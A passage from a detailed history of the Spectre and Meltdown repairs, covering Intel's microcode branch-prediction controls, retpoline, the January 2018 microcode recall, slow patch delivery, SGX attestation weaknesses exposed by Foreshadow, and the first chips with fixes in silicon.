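| Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS) | Stops less privileged code from steering the predictions of more privileged code | On entering the kernel, or the host system in a cloud server | One application or virtual machine can still steer another |
| Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB) | Stops code that ran before the barrier from steering predictions after it | On switching between applications or virtual machines | Works once, so software must repeat it at each switch |
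| Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors (STIBP) | Stops two programs that share a core from steering each other | While a sensitive program runs | Does not separate programs that take turns on the same thread |

Many Intel cores can run two programs at once, a feature called hyper-threading, and the two may share a predictor. That is why STIBP exists alongside the other controls.

Loading the microcode did little by itself. A chip that supports IBRS automatically protects Intel's secure enclaves and a highly privileged mode used for system management, but the operating system has to use the controls to protect anything else. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) says an Intel microcode update disabled the sharing of predictions between two programs on a core, but according to Intel's specification, software has to turn that protection on. Anyone who relied on the controls therefore also needed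 a software update, often from a different company, and that update was nearly useless without the microcode.

A microcode patch has room for only a few steps, but it can restrain a complex branch predictor by changing settings that the chip's designers made adjustable. Microcode does not make the predictions, and an update can't redesign the circuit that does. Gwennap wrote in 1997 that software could disable many features of the P6, including branch prediction, through a special register, and that a patch could use this register as soon as it loaded. Borrello and colleagues describe an internal bus in more recent Intel chips that gives microcode access to the settings of the units in each core.

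Intel has not made the microcode behind IBRS, IBPB and STIBP public, so any account of how it works inside the chip is partly inference. According to the specification, STIBP significantly slows existing Core processors because it disables some of the indirect branch predictors. This strongly suggests that the update gave operating systems access to switches that were already in the circuits. If the designers had provided no way to disable or clear the predictor, microcode could probably have offered only a much blunter measure, and perhaps nothing at all.

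Operating systems could also rely on older security features. Supervisor-Mode Execution Prevention, which major systems already enabled by default, stops the kernel from running an application's code, even speculatively. An attacker trying to misdirect the kernel must therefore find a suitable gadget in the kernel's own code instead of supplying one. This didn't block variant 2, but it made the attack substantially harder to carry out against the kernel, according to Intel's white paper.

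### Retpoline: avoiding the vulnerable predictor

Google developed another mitigation for variant 2, retpoline (short for "return trampoline"), which avoids the vulnerable predictor instead of restraining it. It relies on processors predicting returns separately from other indirect branches.

When a program calls a subroutine, the processor stores the address of the instruction after the call in a small buffer, because the program will probably return there. When the subroutine ends with a return instruction, the processor uses that buffer to predict where the program will go next. The actual destination comes from the program's stack, an area of memory where the call also stored the address, so the prediction is normally correct.

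Retpoline makes them disagree on purpose. In place of an indirect jump, the program runs a short sequence that works as follows:

1. It makes a call, so the processor's buffer now predicts a return to the instruction after the call. That instruction begins a harmless loop.
2. It overwrites the return address on the stack with the real destination of the jump.
3. It executes a return.
4. The processor speculatively goes to the loop and stays there until it has read the real destination from the stack. Then it discards the loop and continues at the right place.

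The speculation still happens, but the attacker can no longer choose where it goes. *Bypassing memory safety mechanisms through speculative control flow hijacks* (2020) describes this as trapping speculation in a loop.

A compiler can make the retpoline substitution automatically, and Intel worked with the developers of several open-source compilers to add support. According to Intel, retpoline may run faster than the microcode controls for some workloads on many of its processors. An operating system vendor could recompile its kernel once and send it to every user, but protecting applications again depended on their individual developers.

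Even retpoline, a repair made by the compiler, needed a microcode update from Intel to be fully effective on Intel Core processors of the Broadwell generation and later. These included the newest Intel Core chips on the market in January 2018.

### Variant 1: one program at a time

No operating system or microcode update could protect every program from variant 1, because the processor cannot distinguish a bounds check that guards a secret from the program's other comparisons. Someone who understands the program has to identify those checks.

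Intel recommended inserting an instruction called LFENCE after the check. It makes the processor finish all earlier instructions before it starts any later ones, even speculatively, so the program can't read past the end of a list before the check finishes. A compiler could put such a barrier after every branch, but Kocher and colleagues warned that this would severely degrade performance. Programmers therefore had to decide which checks needed a barrier.

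Estimates of how hard this would be differed widely. Intel reported that its analysis of the Linux kernel had found only "a handful" of places that needed the barrier, with minimal effect on speed. Kocher and colleagues were more pessimistic, pointing out that protecting only the security-critical routines is not enough because an attacker can exploit any other code in the same process. The two views are partly compatible, because the Linux kernel is a single program with expert maintainers and a chipmaker willing to search it, and most software has neither. Intel's count was also an early one from automated tools, and Intel recommended human inspection because such tools raise false alarms.

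Part of the repair was a change to the definition of LFENCE, an Intel processor instruction. Intel's manuals did not specify how LFENCE affected speculative execution, although it seemed to stop speculation in tests. After reading a draft of the Spectre paper, Intel's engineers told the researchers that they would revise the definition to say that it does. Programmers could then rely on documented behavior rather than on test results.

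A less disruptive method lets the processor continue but makes its wrong guess harmless. Just before using the number from outside, the program runs an instruction that sets it to zero if it is out of range. Because this is a calculation rather than a branch, the processor waits for the answer instead of guessing it. Intel confirmed that several such instructions worked on its then-current processors but warned that they might not work on future ones.

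Web browsers run code from strangers, who cannot be relied on to add barriers. Browser makers therefore reduced the precision of the clocks available to web pages, to make it harder for a page to tell a fast read from a slow one. Kollenda and colleagues applied the same idea in microcode, patching an old AMD processor so that the instruction for reading its clock returned a coarser time. The patched instruction took 15 cycles instead of 7, far less time than having the operating system step in at each reading. But they acknowledged that an attacker can build other clocks, so reducing the built-in clock's precision makes attacks harder without preventing them.

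Two years after the disclosure, *Bypassing memory safety mechanisms through speculative control flow hijacks* still found no mitigation for variant 1 that worked without changes to software.

### What the repairs cost in speed

Early estimates of the slowdown ranged from almost nothing to more than any business could accept. The Register expected the Meltdown defence to slow systems by 5 to 30 percent, depending on the task and the processor. The table shows some of the measurements behind this disagreement. The figures from The Register and from Gruss and colleagues are for page-table isolation in Linux, while eeNews Europe's *Intel white paper addresses Meltdown, Spectre security flaws* gives Intel's own figures for its mitigations on the SYSmark 2014 SE desktop test suite.

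| Workload | Processor | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database, very simple query | Intel | 17 to 23% |
| SYSmark 2014 SE, whole suite | Eighth-generation Intel Core, with solid-state storage | 6% or less |
| SYSmark 2014 SE, individual tests | The same | 2 to 14% |
| Test program, 50,000 system calls a second per processor | x86 without PCID | 2.6% |
| The same | x86 with PCID | 1.1% |
| Test program, over 10 million system calls a second per processor | x86 without PCID | Over 800% |

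The results vary so much because the slowdown from page-table isolation depends on how often a program enters the kernel. Each entry and exit switches page tables, which on older chips empties the processor's cache of recent address lookups, so the processor has to look up the same addresses again. A program that spends its time calculating rarely enters the kernel and slows down very little. A database that answers trivial queries slows down more because it does little except receive and send messages, both of which go through the kernel.

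The test program's figures support this explanation. A slowdown of 2.6 percent at 50,000 calls a second is roughly half a microsecond per call. A delay that small is imperceptible until a program makes millions of calls a second, when it takes up most of the program's time. Gruss and colleagues thought no real application was likely to come close to the extreme case. They chose the rate of 50,000 because it was about the rate of Netflix's database services, the highest among the Netflix services studied.

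PCID is another feature that was already in many chips. It labels entries in the lookup cache so that those for both maps can stay there together. In the Netflix example, it cut the slowdown by more than half. Intel had not added it to address Meltdown, and Linux developers had made little use of it before. Owners of older processors without PCID got the same protection with a larger slowdown, though some could recover the lost speed by tuning. With larger memory pages, which need fewer lookups, the test program ran faster at realistic call rates than it had before the repair.

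The variant 2 controls also reduced performance. STIBP slowed both programs sharing a core, so Intel advised against leaving it on for all applications and suggested it for especially sensitive ones. The first form of IBRS was slow partly because some processors required the operating system to set it again at every entry to the kernel, even if it was already on. Later chips removed that requirement. At the National Academies workshop in October 2018, Kocher said that the microcode mitigations significantly reduced performance and only partly addressed the problem. According to the National Academies' *Workshop Context and the Story of Spectre*, he also said that the first versions had made some systems unstable because the rush had left little time for testing.

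## January 2018 to 2019: releasing, recalling and installing the patches

Intel released its first microcode against variant 2 in early January 2018 and two weeks later told everyone to stop installing it. Intel took until mid-March to release replacements for recent processors. Computer makers still had to pass the updates on, and owners had to install them.

### Two weeks from release to recall

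The first release was a microcode package dated 8 January, according to *Intel Identifies Cause of Reboot Issue* (Nestor, 2018). Three days later, in *Security First Pledge* (Krzanich, 2018), Intel's chief executive publicly promised updates by 15 January for at least 90 percent of the processors Intel had introduced in the previous five years, and for the rest by the end of the month.

On the same day, Intel admitted that some computers were restarting more often after installing the new firmware. Its statement, reprinted in TechPowerUp's *Intel Acknowledges* (2018), mentioned reports from "a few customers" with Haswell and Broadwell processors, which date from 2013 and 2014. On 17 January, Intel executive Navin Shenoy said that Sandy Bridge, Ivy Bridge, Skylake and Kaby Lake processors were also affected. Of the processors from the previous five years, only the newest, Coffee Lake, still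 seemed to be unaffected, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spectre CPU patches can cause unwanted reboots, Intel warns* (2018).

On 22 January, Intel advised computer makers, cloud providers, software vendors and end users to stop installing the updates. Shenoy apologised for the disruption. Fortune (2018) reported that he also acknowledged "unpredictable" behaviour besides the restarts. By then Intel had found the cause of the restarts on Haswell and Broadwell. Over the weekend it had sent its partners an early version of the corrected microcode for testing, according to the statement quoted in Firmware Security's *Intel* (2018).

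Owners who had already installed the faulty version could wait for the new version or go back to the previous one. Going back made the computer stable again but removed the microcode's protection against variant 2, as Intel warned in the fuller text of its advice at AskWoody. The defences against Meltdown and variant 1 remained because they did not depend on microcode. In the meantime, Intel pointed customers to retpoline for variant 2, according to ITPro's *Intel's Meltdown and Spectre patches cause reboots and hurt performance*.

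ITPro also reported Intel's announcement that it had issued updates for 90 percent of its recent processors. Intel had therefore met its first deadline, but largely with microcode that it would soon ask people not to use. The figure counted released updates, so it gives little indication of how many computers were safer.

Ronak Singhal, who oversaw the architecture of Intel's processors, later gave a partial explanation. He told Pressman that the patches relied on techniques Intel had never used before and in some cases "didn't work as intended" (*How Intel Is Moving From Software Fixes to Hardware Redesigns*, 2018). Only a tiny proportion of computers crashed, but that was enough to alarm the companies that sold them. Singhal's account is compatible with Kocher's complaint that the rush left little time for testing, since unfamiliar techniques need more of it.

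### Seven weeks to replace it

Intel released the replacement microcode first for its Skylake processors, then for Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake, according to SecurityWeek's *Intel Shares Details on New CPUs With Spectre, Meltdown Protections*. By 23 February, it had released finished microcode to computer makers for the sixth, seventh and eighth generations of Core processors and for some recent server chips, according to Redmond Magazine's *Intel Updates Microcode Guide To Address Meltdown Attacks* (2018).

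Customers could follow the progress of each update in a table that Intel kept revising. In the February edition of Intel's *microcode revision guidance* (2018), updates passed through four stages: planning, early validation, a "beta" that customers received under a confidentiality agreement, and production. In that edition the beta was meant to get customers' feedback, but in the March edition it was for "all customers to validate". The new wording suggests that Intel wanted its customers to do more of the testing after the recall, although Intel did not explain the change.

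Part of the recall proved unnecessary. Intel had withdrawn an update for most Skylake desktop and laptop chips, but further tests showed that it did not have the stability problem, and Intel released it again unchanged. Owners of these chips had gone without a defence for weeks because Intel could not quickly tell which of its updates were faulty.

On 15 March, Krzanich announced microcode for "100 percent" of the affected products that Intel had launched in the past five years. His statement, reprinted by TechPowerUp (2018), came nine and a half months after Horn's report, ten weeks after the public disclosure and six weeks after the deadline in his pledge.

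### The processors Intel left out

Krzanich had promised to turn to older products next. On 2 April, Intel abandoned updates for some of them, marking the updates "stopped" in a new edition of its *microcode revision guidance* (2018). The affected products were Bloomfield, Clarksfield, Gulftown, Harpertown, Jasper Forest, Penryn, Wolfdale, Yorkfield and the phone chip SoFIA 3GR. Intel had made all of them except SoFIA between 2007 and 2011, according to AIwire's *Intel Reverses Course on Patching Older Chips for Spectre/Meltdown* (2018). The list covered more than 230 processor models, according to a count by The Register that Hexus repeated.

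Intel gave three possible reasons without saying which applied to which chip. Some circuits made a practical variant 2 mitigation impossible. For some products, little system software would support one, and customers had told Intel that most of these products were in "closed systems", where an attacker would have less opportunity to run code.

The first reason does not seem to explain every case in the table. Some Bloomfield desktop chips have the same processor identifier as the Nehalem EP server chips, which did receive an update. The same is true of Clarksfield and Lynnfield, and of Gulftown and Westmere EP. Since the identifier specifies a chip's design down to the stepping, Intel had apparently already written a mitigation for nearly the same circuits. If this inference from the identifiers is right, testing costs and weak demand are the likelier obstacles for these three families.

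Owners of the abandoned chips could still install the operating system's protection against Meltdown and use retpoline, which needed new microcode only on Broadwell and later processors. But they did not get the new controls over branch prediction, which only Intel could supply because the processors accept only microcode that Intel has signed.

### From the chipmaker to the owner

In January 2018, new microcode usually reached PCs through a firmware update, often called a BIOS update after the program that starts a PC. Intel gave the microcode to computer makers, which built it into the firmware for each of their models, tested the result and published it. Owners then had to find the right file, install it and restart their machines. Even after Intel found the cause of the reboots, owners had to wait for computer makers to test the correction (MCPmag, *Intel Roots Out Cause of Reboot Problems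 After Meltdown Patch*, 2018).

Computer makers test firmware updates carefully because a failed one can leave a computer unable to start. Updates can also fail to reach users. According to Schneier's *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, Intel had repaired another processor component in November 2017 but could not send the update to users itself, and some hardware companies could not get it to their customers. Some of the new patches also required users to switch off the computer's password, so large organisations could not install them automatically.

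Owners also needed the matching operating system patch, as Dell (2018) told its customers. Businesses also had to consider the risk of outages. SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security advice, recommended never updating servers automatically, citing the performance and stability problems of the Spectre and Meltdown patches.

When the operating system loads microcode, the update doesn't have to come from the computer maker. Intel writes one update for each kind of processor, and the operating system vendor can send it to every machine that has one. This method doesn't change the firmware, so it carries much less risk of permanent damage. Microsoft began offering Intel's variant 2 microcode this way, at first as a separate download for one version of Windows 10 and its server equivalent, according to Security Affairs' *Microsoft released Windows Updates that include Intel’s Spectre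 microcode patches*.

Intel then made this route a priority. *The Long Game* dates Intel's first microcode update that an operating system could load to June 2018, and says that the company has used automatic delivery whenever possible since then. The date is puzzling, because operating system vendors were among the companies that Intel had told to withdraw the faulty microcode in January. Intel may mean the first update prepared for automatic delivery through services such as Windows Update. Its August 2018 guidance shows which updates an operating system could deliver, and they covered many processor families going back to Nehalem.

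In *SoK*, a study better known as SGX.Fail, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues measured how long the firmware route takes. They downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers (ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI) and searched the files for microcode. For six Intel flaws disclosed between 2018 and 2020, they counted the days from disclosure until a repaired BIOS appeared for each product. About 5,300 of the updates were the first to repair one of these flaws on a particular product.

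| Route | Delay after public disclosure |
|---|---|
| BIOS update, HP | Median of 25 days |
| BIOS update, typical manufacturer of the six | Median of 52 days |
| BIOS update, Lenovo | Median of 125 days |
| Windows update from Microsoft, six flaws | 0, 0, 7, 50, 83 and 83 days |

The BIOS figures are optimistic because Van Schaik and colleagues could count only the updates that manufacturers had published, so the median excludes products that never received one. Microsoft's record is uneven, but half of its updates arrived within a week. Some of the longer delays also started at Intel, which released its fix for one of the six flaws three months after first acknowledging the problem.

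### How many owners installed the updates

These figures all measure when updates became available. Installation is harder to measure, and the early surveys covered phones and Windows, not Intel's microcode. The best sample comes from Bridgeway, a British company that manages phones and tablets for employers and could read the software version on each device. Computer Weekly's *Most UK enterprise mobiles not patched for Meltdown and Spectre* reported Bridgeway's first results, and CRN's *Mobile Devices Are Getting Overlooked In Spectre And Meltdown Response* reported newer ones a month later. The security company Barkly surveyed IT staff about their employers' computers. Business Wire carried Barkly's announcement, and MSPoweruser's *Only 4% of Enterprise companies are fully patched against Spectre and Meltdown* reported further results.

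| Source of data | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bridgeway, 100,000 corporate phones and tablets in the UK | January 2018 | 4% had the patches, and 24% were too old to receive them |
| Bridgeway, corporate phones and tablets, mostly in Europe | February 2018 | About 14% had the patches |
| Barkly, survey of organisations | One month after the January Windows update | A third had the update on 25% or less of their machines |
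| Barkly, survey of organisations | Early 2018 | 75% had begun patching, and 4% had finished |

Bridgeway counted real devices, while Barkly surveyed IT staff and had security products to sell. Some of those staff may not have known whether their machines were protected, since only 41 percent of respondents had heard of the script Microsoft had published to check Windows computers for the protections. Both sources still indicate that most machines were unprotected a month or more after the first patches came out.

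The faulty microcode probably slowed installation further and may have delayed later patches too. Respondents to Barkly's survey blamed withdrawn firmware updates, among other problems, for the slow progress, and 72 percent of organisations planned to install future patches more slowly. It is sensible for any one company to wait a few weeks to see whether an update causes crashes, but attackers can exploit a publicly known flaw during that time.

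Good figures on microcode installation are scarce. Van Schaik and colleagues could not check firmware versions remotely and could only conjecture that many machines never received the updates. Intel later blamed slow patching mainly on human error, the difficulty of taking important systems offline, and the lack of a shared list of company assets between security and IT teams. It took these causes from a survey that the Ponemon Institute prepared in March 2021.

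Old microcode was still a problem in November 2024, when Hansen, the Intel engineer who had reworked KAISER, proposed in *x86/cpu/bugs* that Linux should report old Intel microcode as a vulnerability in its own right. Hansen wrote: "You can't practically run old microcode and consider a system secure". Owners can learn from such a warning that their microcode is out of date, but it gives nobody else the power to make them update it.

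### Proving to a distant party that a machine is patched

An outside party gets some of that power if it can refuse to deal with out-of-date machines. To do this, it needs proof of what a machine is running, because the owner could lie. Remote attestation provides that proof as a statement signed by the chip. Some proposals for AI chips also depend on remote attestation.

Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of many Intel processors, lets a program set up an enclave, an area of memory that even the operating system is not supposed to be able to read. A company can then send a secret, such as the key to an encrypted film, to a computer whose owner it does not trust. Before sending the secret, the company checks that the enclave is genuine through a process called attestation, which Intel built into SGX. The enclave first identifies itself to a special Intel enclave on the same chip,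 which uses a secret attestation key to sign a "quote" containing a fingerprint of the program's code. The company forwards the quote to Intel's servers, which check the signature and reply with a status for the machine.

Foreshadow, which two groups of researchers disclosed on 14 August 2018, undermined this arrangement. It belongs to the L1TF family of flaws and works much like Meltdown but reads data from the processor's innermost cache. An attacker could use it to read an enclave's memory, including that of the Intel enclave that held the attestation key. Anyone with a stolen key could sign quotes for an unprotected program running outside SGX, and Intel's servers would confirm them as genuine.

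Intel had expected to need a way back from such a failure. Anati (2016), in *TEE*, a talk by one of its engineers, had already dealt with the importance of updating the trusted computing base, or TCB. This is everything that has to work correctly for an enclave to be safe, including the processor, its microcode and Intel's own enclaves. Restoring trust after a flaw in any of these is called TCB recovery. On the SGX machines that van Schaik and colleagues studied most closely, it works as follows:

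1. Intel writes microcode that blocks the attack and raises the machine's security version number.
2. Each computer maker builds the microcode into a BIOS update for each affected model.
3. The owner installs the update and restarts. The BIOS loads the new microcode before the processor derives its secret keys. A processor can derive keys only for its current version number and lower ones, so a machine with old microcode cannot pass itself off as a patched one.
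4. On a date that Intel chooses, its servers stop describing machines with the old version as "trusted" and start describing them as "out of date".
5. Each company that relies on SGX decides whether to refuse the machines that are out of date.

A machine may also be only partly protected, for example because it has the right microcode but the wrong settings. Full protection against Foreshadow required hyper-threading to be off, because a program sharing the core with an enclave could otherwise spy on it.

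Loading microcode through the operating system does not help with step 3. Microcode loaded by Windows blocks the attack, but it arrives after the processor has derived its keys, so the version number stays the same and Intel's servers still report the machine as out of date. SGX works this way because it has to protect an enclave even from a malicious operating system, so it cannot rely on one to install the repair. Owners could use the fast route unless they had to prove that their machines were safe, which required the slow one.

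### What happened when services relied on it

SGX.Fail found that Intel itself could be slow to take step 4. On 9 August 2022, researchers disclosed two more flaws that exposed data in enclaves. Two months later, Intel's servers still reported vulnerable machines as trusted, and Intel planned to change this only by 7 March 2023, almost seven months after disclosure. After van Schaik and colleagues showed Intel what an attacker could do in the meantime, Intel brought the date forward to 29 November 2022 for some machines and to January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. Intel probably wanted to give computer makers time to publish their updates, because an earlier date would have shut out owners who had no update to install.

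The researchers demonstrated the danger on the Secret network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' transactions private and was worth about $150 million in October 2022. Every computer that joined received the same master secret, which the network had not changed since it began running private contracts in September 2020. They bought a server with one of the new flaws, passed the network's attestation check and extracted the master secret. The secret would have let them read every private transaction in the network's history, though they decrypted only their own.

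Two features of the network's design made the damage worse. The network checked each machine only when it joined and did not require a new attestation after restarts or upgrades. All the machines also shared one secret, so a single vulnerable server could expose everyone. The network blocked vulnerable machines from joining and switched to a new secret, but it could not make the old transactions private again.

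PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC, failed at step 5. Intel's servers correctly identified outdated machines, but the program's maker, CyberLink, accepted them anyway. Van Schaik and colleagues used Foreshadow to steal the attestation key from a Skylake laptop processor. They used it to run CyberLink's supposedly protected code outside SGX, pass the checks on CyberLink's server and obtain the disc decryption keys. They then played a film on a Linux computer with no SGX support.

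The laptop processor in the Foreshadow attack was running the same Skylake microcode that Intel had withdrawn in January 2018 and later rereleased unchanged. It was fully up to date against Spectre variant 2, and one later update would have protected it from Foreshadow. A machine that met a service's security requirements in April could therefore be unsafe by August, so the service has to keep raising those requirements to stay protected.

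CyberLink could use attestation to identify outdated machines accurately and refuse them, but it had no commercial reason to do so. Its customers wanted to watch films, and many would not have known how to update a BIOS. Refusing outdated machines would have turned away paying customers, some of whom had computers that could no longer reach trusted status. A regulator would not lose sales by refusing outdated machines, but it would face complaints from owners whose suppliers had not yet sent them an update.

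Intel has since removed one of the delays by letting operating systems load microcode and raise the security version number without waiting for a BIOS update, on machines that use its newer attestation system. In a talk on the study, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues recommended that future designs have better mechanisms for "fast and automatic updates". But if such a mechanism had existed in January 2018, and services had required the latest version, the faulty microcode would have reached far more computers before Intel recalled it.

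## August 2018 to 2019: the first chips with fixes in silicon

On 15 March 2018, Krzanich announced microcode for all of Intel's recent processors and promised hardware fixes in new ones. In a statement quoted in Laptop Mag's *Intel Vows Meltdown, Spectre Hardware Fixes This Year* (2018), he wrote that Intel had "redesigned parts of the processor" to add "protective walls" between applications and privilege levels. These walls would protect against variant 2 and Meltdown, while software would still address variant 1. The changes would begin with Cascade Lake, Intel's next server processor, and with eighth-generation Core processors due in the second half of 2018.

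Intel only partly kept this promise. The new Core processors came out on time but still relied on microcode for variant 2. Cascade Lake had hardware protections against both flaws. Pressman had reported that it was due in the fourth quarter of 2018, but Intel launched it in April 2019.

### What each chip repaired

A table in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* shows how each supported processor handles each flaw. An entry may read "Not Affected" or list the fix as hardware, microcode, software or a combination. The table below uses these entries for the first corrected Intel chips and adds AMD's Zen 2. Months are counted from Horn's report of 1 June 2017.

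| Processor | Launch | Months | Meltdown | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskey Lake, eighth-generation Core for laptops | August 2018 | 15 | Fixed in silicon | Microcode and software |
| First ninth-generation Core for desktops | October 2018 | 16 | Fixed in silicon | Microcode and software |
| Cascade Lake, for servers | April 2019 | 22 | Fixed in silicon | Silicon and software |
| AMD Zen 2 | July 2019 | 25 | Never vulnerable | Silicon and software |
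| Ice Lake, tenth-generation Core for laptops | August 2019 | 26 | Fixed in silicon | Silicon and software |

The first laptops with Whiskey Lake were due in the autumn of 2018, according to CRN's *Intel Hardware Fixes For Spectre, Meltdown & More*, so buyers waited a little longer than these dates suggest.

The 15-month figure is measured from Google's report of Spectre, but Whiskey Lake's new circuits fixed Meltdown, not Spectre. Google reported Meltdown up to eight weeks after Spectre, so that fix took between 13 and 15 months. Variant 2, the Spectre flaw that Intel did address in silicon, took 22 months.

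Cutress (2018), in *Spectre and Meltdown in Hardware*, reported that the variant 2 fix had taken longer to develop, and an Intel spokesperson told CRN that the difference came from the complexity of the flaws. That explanation fits the repairs. The Meltdown fix makes an existing permission check act sooner, while the variant 2 fix has to separate one program's branch predictions from another's and keep the predictor fast.

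Whiskey Lake and the ninth-generation Core also had a silicon fix for L1TF, although researchers had disclosed it only two weeks before Whiskey Lake's launch. Like Meltdown, L1TF occurs because a page-table check takes effect too late. One circuit change may therefore have fixed both flaws, but Intel has published too little about its changes to be sure.

Laptops and desktops probably got hardware protection against variant 2 before Ice Lake. Intel's table lists the variant 2 fix as "Hardware + Software" for two later revisions of the Whiskey Lake and ninth-generation designs. These are also the only eighth- and ninth-generation Core chips in the table that are unaffected by microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), a family of flaws disclosed in May 2019. That month, an Intel spokesperson told The Register (2019) that many recent chips of those two generations already addressed MDS in hardware.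 If so, the revised chips were out by then, less than two years after Horn's report and at about the same time as Cascade Lake.

### New steppings under new names

Whiskey Lake, the ninth-generation Core and Cascade Lake were all revisions of designs that Intel was already selling, as their processor identifiers show. An identifier gives a design's family and model and ends with its stepping, a single hexadecimal digit (A comes after 9). When Intel revises the circuits but keeps the design, only this last digit changes.

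| Chip vulnerable to Meltdown | Identifier | Corrected chip | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake Server, Xeon Scalable | 50653 | Cascade Lake, second-generation Xeon Scalable | 50656 |
| Eighth-generation Core for laptops | 806EA | Whiskey Lake, eighth-generation Core | 806EB |
| Coffee Lake S for desktops | 906EB | Coffee Lake S, ninth-generation Core | 906EC |

Intel thus sold a new stepping of its 2017 server processor as a second generation. The identifiers do not show how much of the chip changed, and a new stepping can include new features as well as repairs. Ice Lake, by contrast, was a new design, and its identifier, 706E5, has its own model number.

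Most steppings exist to correct errors in the previous one. A factory makes a first batch of chips, engineers test them, and the company corrects the design and orders revised masks. A chip may go through several steppings before one is good enough to sell. For example, Intel engineer Tony Luck (2019) wrote in a Linux kernel mailing list post, *Is 2nd Generation Intel(R) Xeon(R) Processors (Formerly Cascade Lake) affected by MDS*, that stepping 5 of Cascade Lake was a preproduction version. Customers received stepping 6 or later, which had the hardware defence against MDS.

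Cascade Lake seems to have gained other fixes late in its development. In August 2018, Cutress listed it as relying on firmware to protect against variant 3a, a related flaw that lets a program read certain system registers. Intel's November 2024 table lists the production chip as unaffected. If both tables are right, the delay to April 2019 at least left time for a more complete fix.

Some new products had no silicon fix. Intel launched another family of eighth-generation laptop processors, Amber Lake, at the same time as Whiskey Lake. According to Cutress, Whiskey Lake was a new revision of the silicon, made on a newer version of Intel's 14-nanometre process, while Amber Lake reused the silicon of an earlier chip, Kaby Lake Refresh, and so kept all its flaws. Shilov (2018), in *Intel's New Core and Xeon W-3175X Processors*, reported that the new ninth-generation chips announced in October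 had the Meltdown fix, but the Xeon W-3175X and the refreshed Core-X line, announced at the same event, did not, because Intel had built them from existing silicon.

A product therefore got the fix if Intel was making new masks for it, and its name and launch date did not reliably indicate whether it had the fix. Intel later added to the confusion by selling a corrected stepping of Amber Lake under the same name.

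Both customers and specialists found this confusing. On Intel's support forum, Brian4847 quoted the March promise and asked which eighth-generation processors had the fix, but none of those then on sale did. The customer had nearly bought one instead of a cheaper seventh-generation chip for the extra security, and asked Intel to list the fixes on its product pages. A support agent replied with a link to general information. When Intel made the promise, Smith (2018), in *Intel Publishes Spectre & Meltdown Hardware Plans*, could not establish which Core processors it meant. Intel's briefing for the Whiskey Lake launch did not mention the fixes, so Cutress had to ask about them.

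### Why the first fixes did not need a new design

Another forum user called Intel's promise a lie and predicted no silicon fixes for two to four years. That would have been a reasonable guess if Intel had needed to design new processors from scratch, but it instead changed parts of products already in development.

By the start of July 2017, according to Pressman, Intel and other chipmakers had understood the scale of the problem and set up groups to work on it. Singhal held a conference call every morning, sometimes for two hours, with offices in Oregon, California, Texas and Israel, whose time zones let work continue around the clock. The plan from the outset was to release software fixes first and build protections into later chips. Pressman does not say when the circuit designers started work.

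In March 2018, Krzanich wrote, in effect, that Intel had the redesign, and he promised products within months. Design work on the first fixes was therefore probably well advanced by then, nine and a half months after Horn's report. Whiskey Lake followed five months later, and the interval must have included a good deal of manufacturing and testing.

Intel was also lucky in its timing. It was still releasing revisions of its 14-nanometre designs, so it could put the Meltdown repair into products that already had launch dates and customers. Smith described Cascade Lake as a refresh of the existing Skylake server family. Whiskey Lake was moving to a newer version of the manufacturing process, so it presumably needed new masks anyway. If Intel had just finished a series of revisions and its next design had been years away, it would have had to make a new stepping for security alone or wait for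 the next product. This is an inference from the order of events, since Intel has not described how it chose which chips to change.

Designers can make only limited changes when they revise an existing product. Laptop Mag suggested in March 2018 that the fixes might be partial for this reason, and Whiskey Lake's were, with no new circuits against variant 2.

### One to two product generations?

People often summarise the wait for corrected silicon as one to two product generations, which is roughly right if you go by brand names and count from the chips on sale in January 2018. The ninth-generation Core and Cascade Lake came one generation later, and Ice Lake came two. Zen 2 came one generation later in servers and two in desktops. Whiskey Lake is an exception because it belonged to the same eighth generation as vulnerable chips already on sale.

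But Intel designed no new processors for its first three corrected products, although the phrase suggests that it had to design one or two. Only Zen 2 and Ice Lake had new cores, and a new core takes so long to develop that AMD and Intel must have started on them before they knew of the flaws. Generations are also an unreliable unit, because Intel's table lists one stepping, 806E9, under both the seventh and the eighth generation of Core.

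Months are a more useful measure, as long as the repair is also specified. Intel needed about 15 months to put a simple repair into a revision that was already under way, and about 22 months for a harder repair. The record includes no processor whose design began after June 2017 because of these flaws and that was sold by the end of 2019, so it offers little evidence of how long that would take.

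### How enhanced IBRS works

Intel lists the variant 2 fix on Cascade Lake as "Hardware + Software" because the operating system still has to turn on the control that the new circuits provide. This control, enhanced IBRS, is an improved version of the control Intel added by microcode in January 2018. The operating system can turn on enhanced IBRS once, at startup, instead of at every entry to the kernel.

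Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek studied both versions in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), and Behrens's MIT doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (2022), gives the details. Intel does not publish the design of its predictors, so they had to determine by experiment when a processor followed a planted prediction. They trained the predictor to expect a jump to a routine containing a division, then changed the jump's real destination to a routine that did nothing. Processors have a counter that records how long their division circuit has been active, and a rise in it showed that the processor had speculatively run the first routine.

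On the older Broadwell and Skylake chips, the original IBRS protected the kernel but restricted prediction much more than Intel had described. It stopped the processor from predicting any indirect branches, even those of an application that had trained the predictor only with its own earlier branches. On Cascade Lake and Ice Lake, enhanced IBRS kept applications from influencing the kernel's branch predictions but still allowed predictions within the same privilege level. Behrens infers that Intel either split the predictor's table in two or tagged each entry as coming from the kernel or an application. Either design would match Krzanich's description of partitioning.

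With enhanced IBRS on, entering the kernel usually took about 70 cycles in the experiments, but one entry in every 8 to 20 took 210 cycles longer. In some tests, planted predictions survived the fast entries but not the slow ones. Behrens suspects that Intel added a further precaution that it does not promise in its documentation.

The partition only separates the kernel from applications, so the operating system still needs IBPB when it switches between applications. The partition also doesn't separate kernel branches from each other, so one can cause the processor to mispredict another. Researchers later built attacks on this weakness.

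### AMD's Zen 2 and Arm's cores

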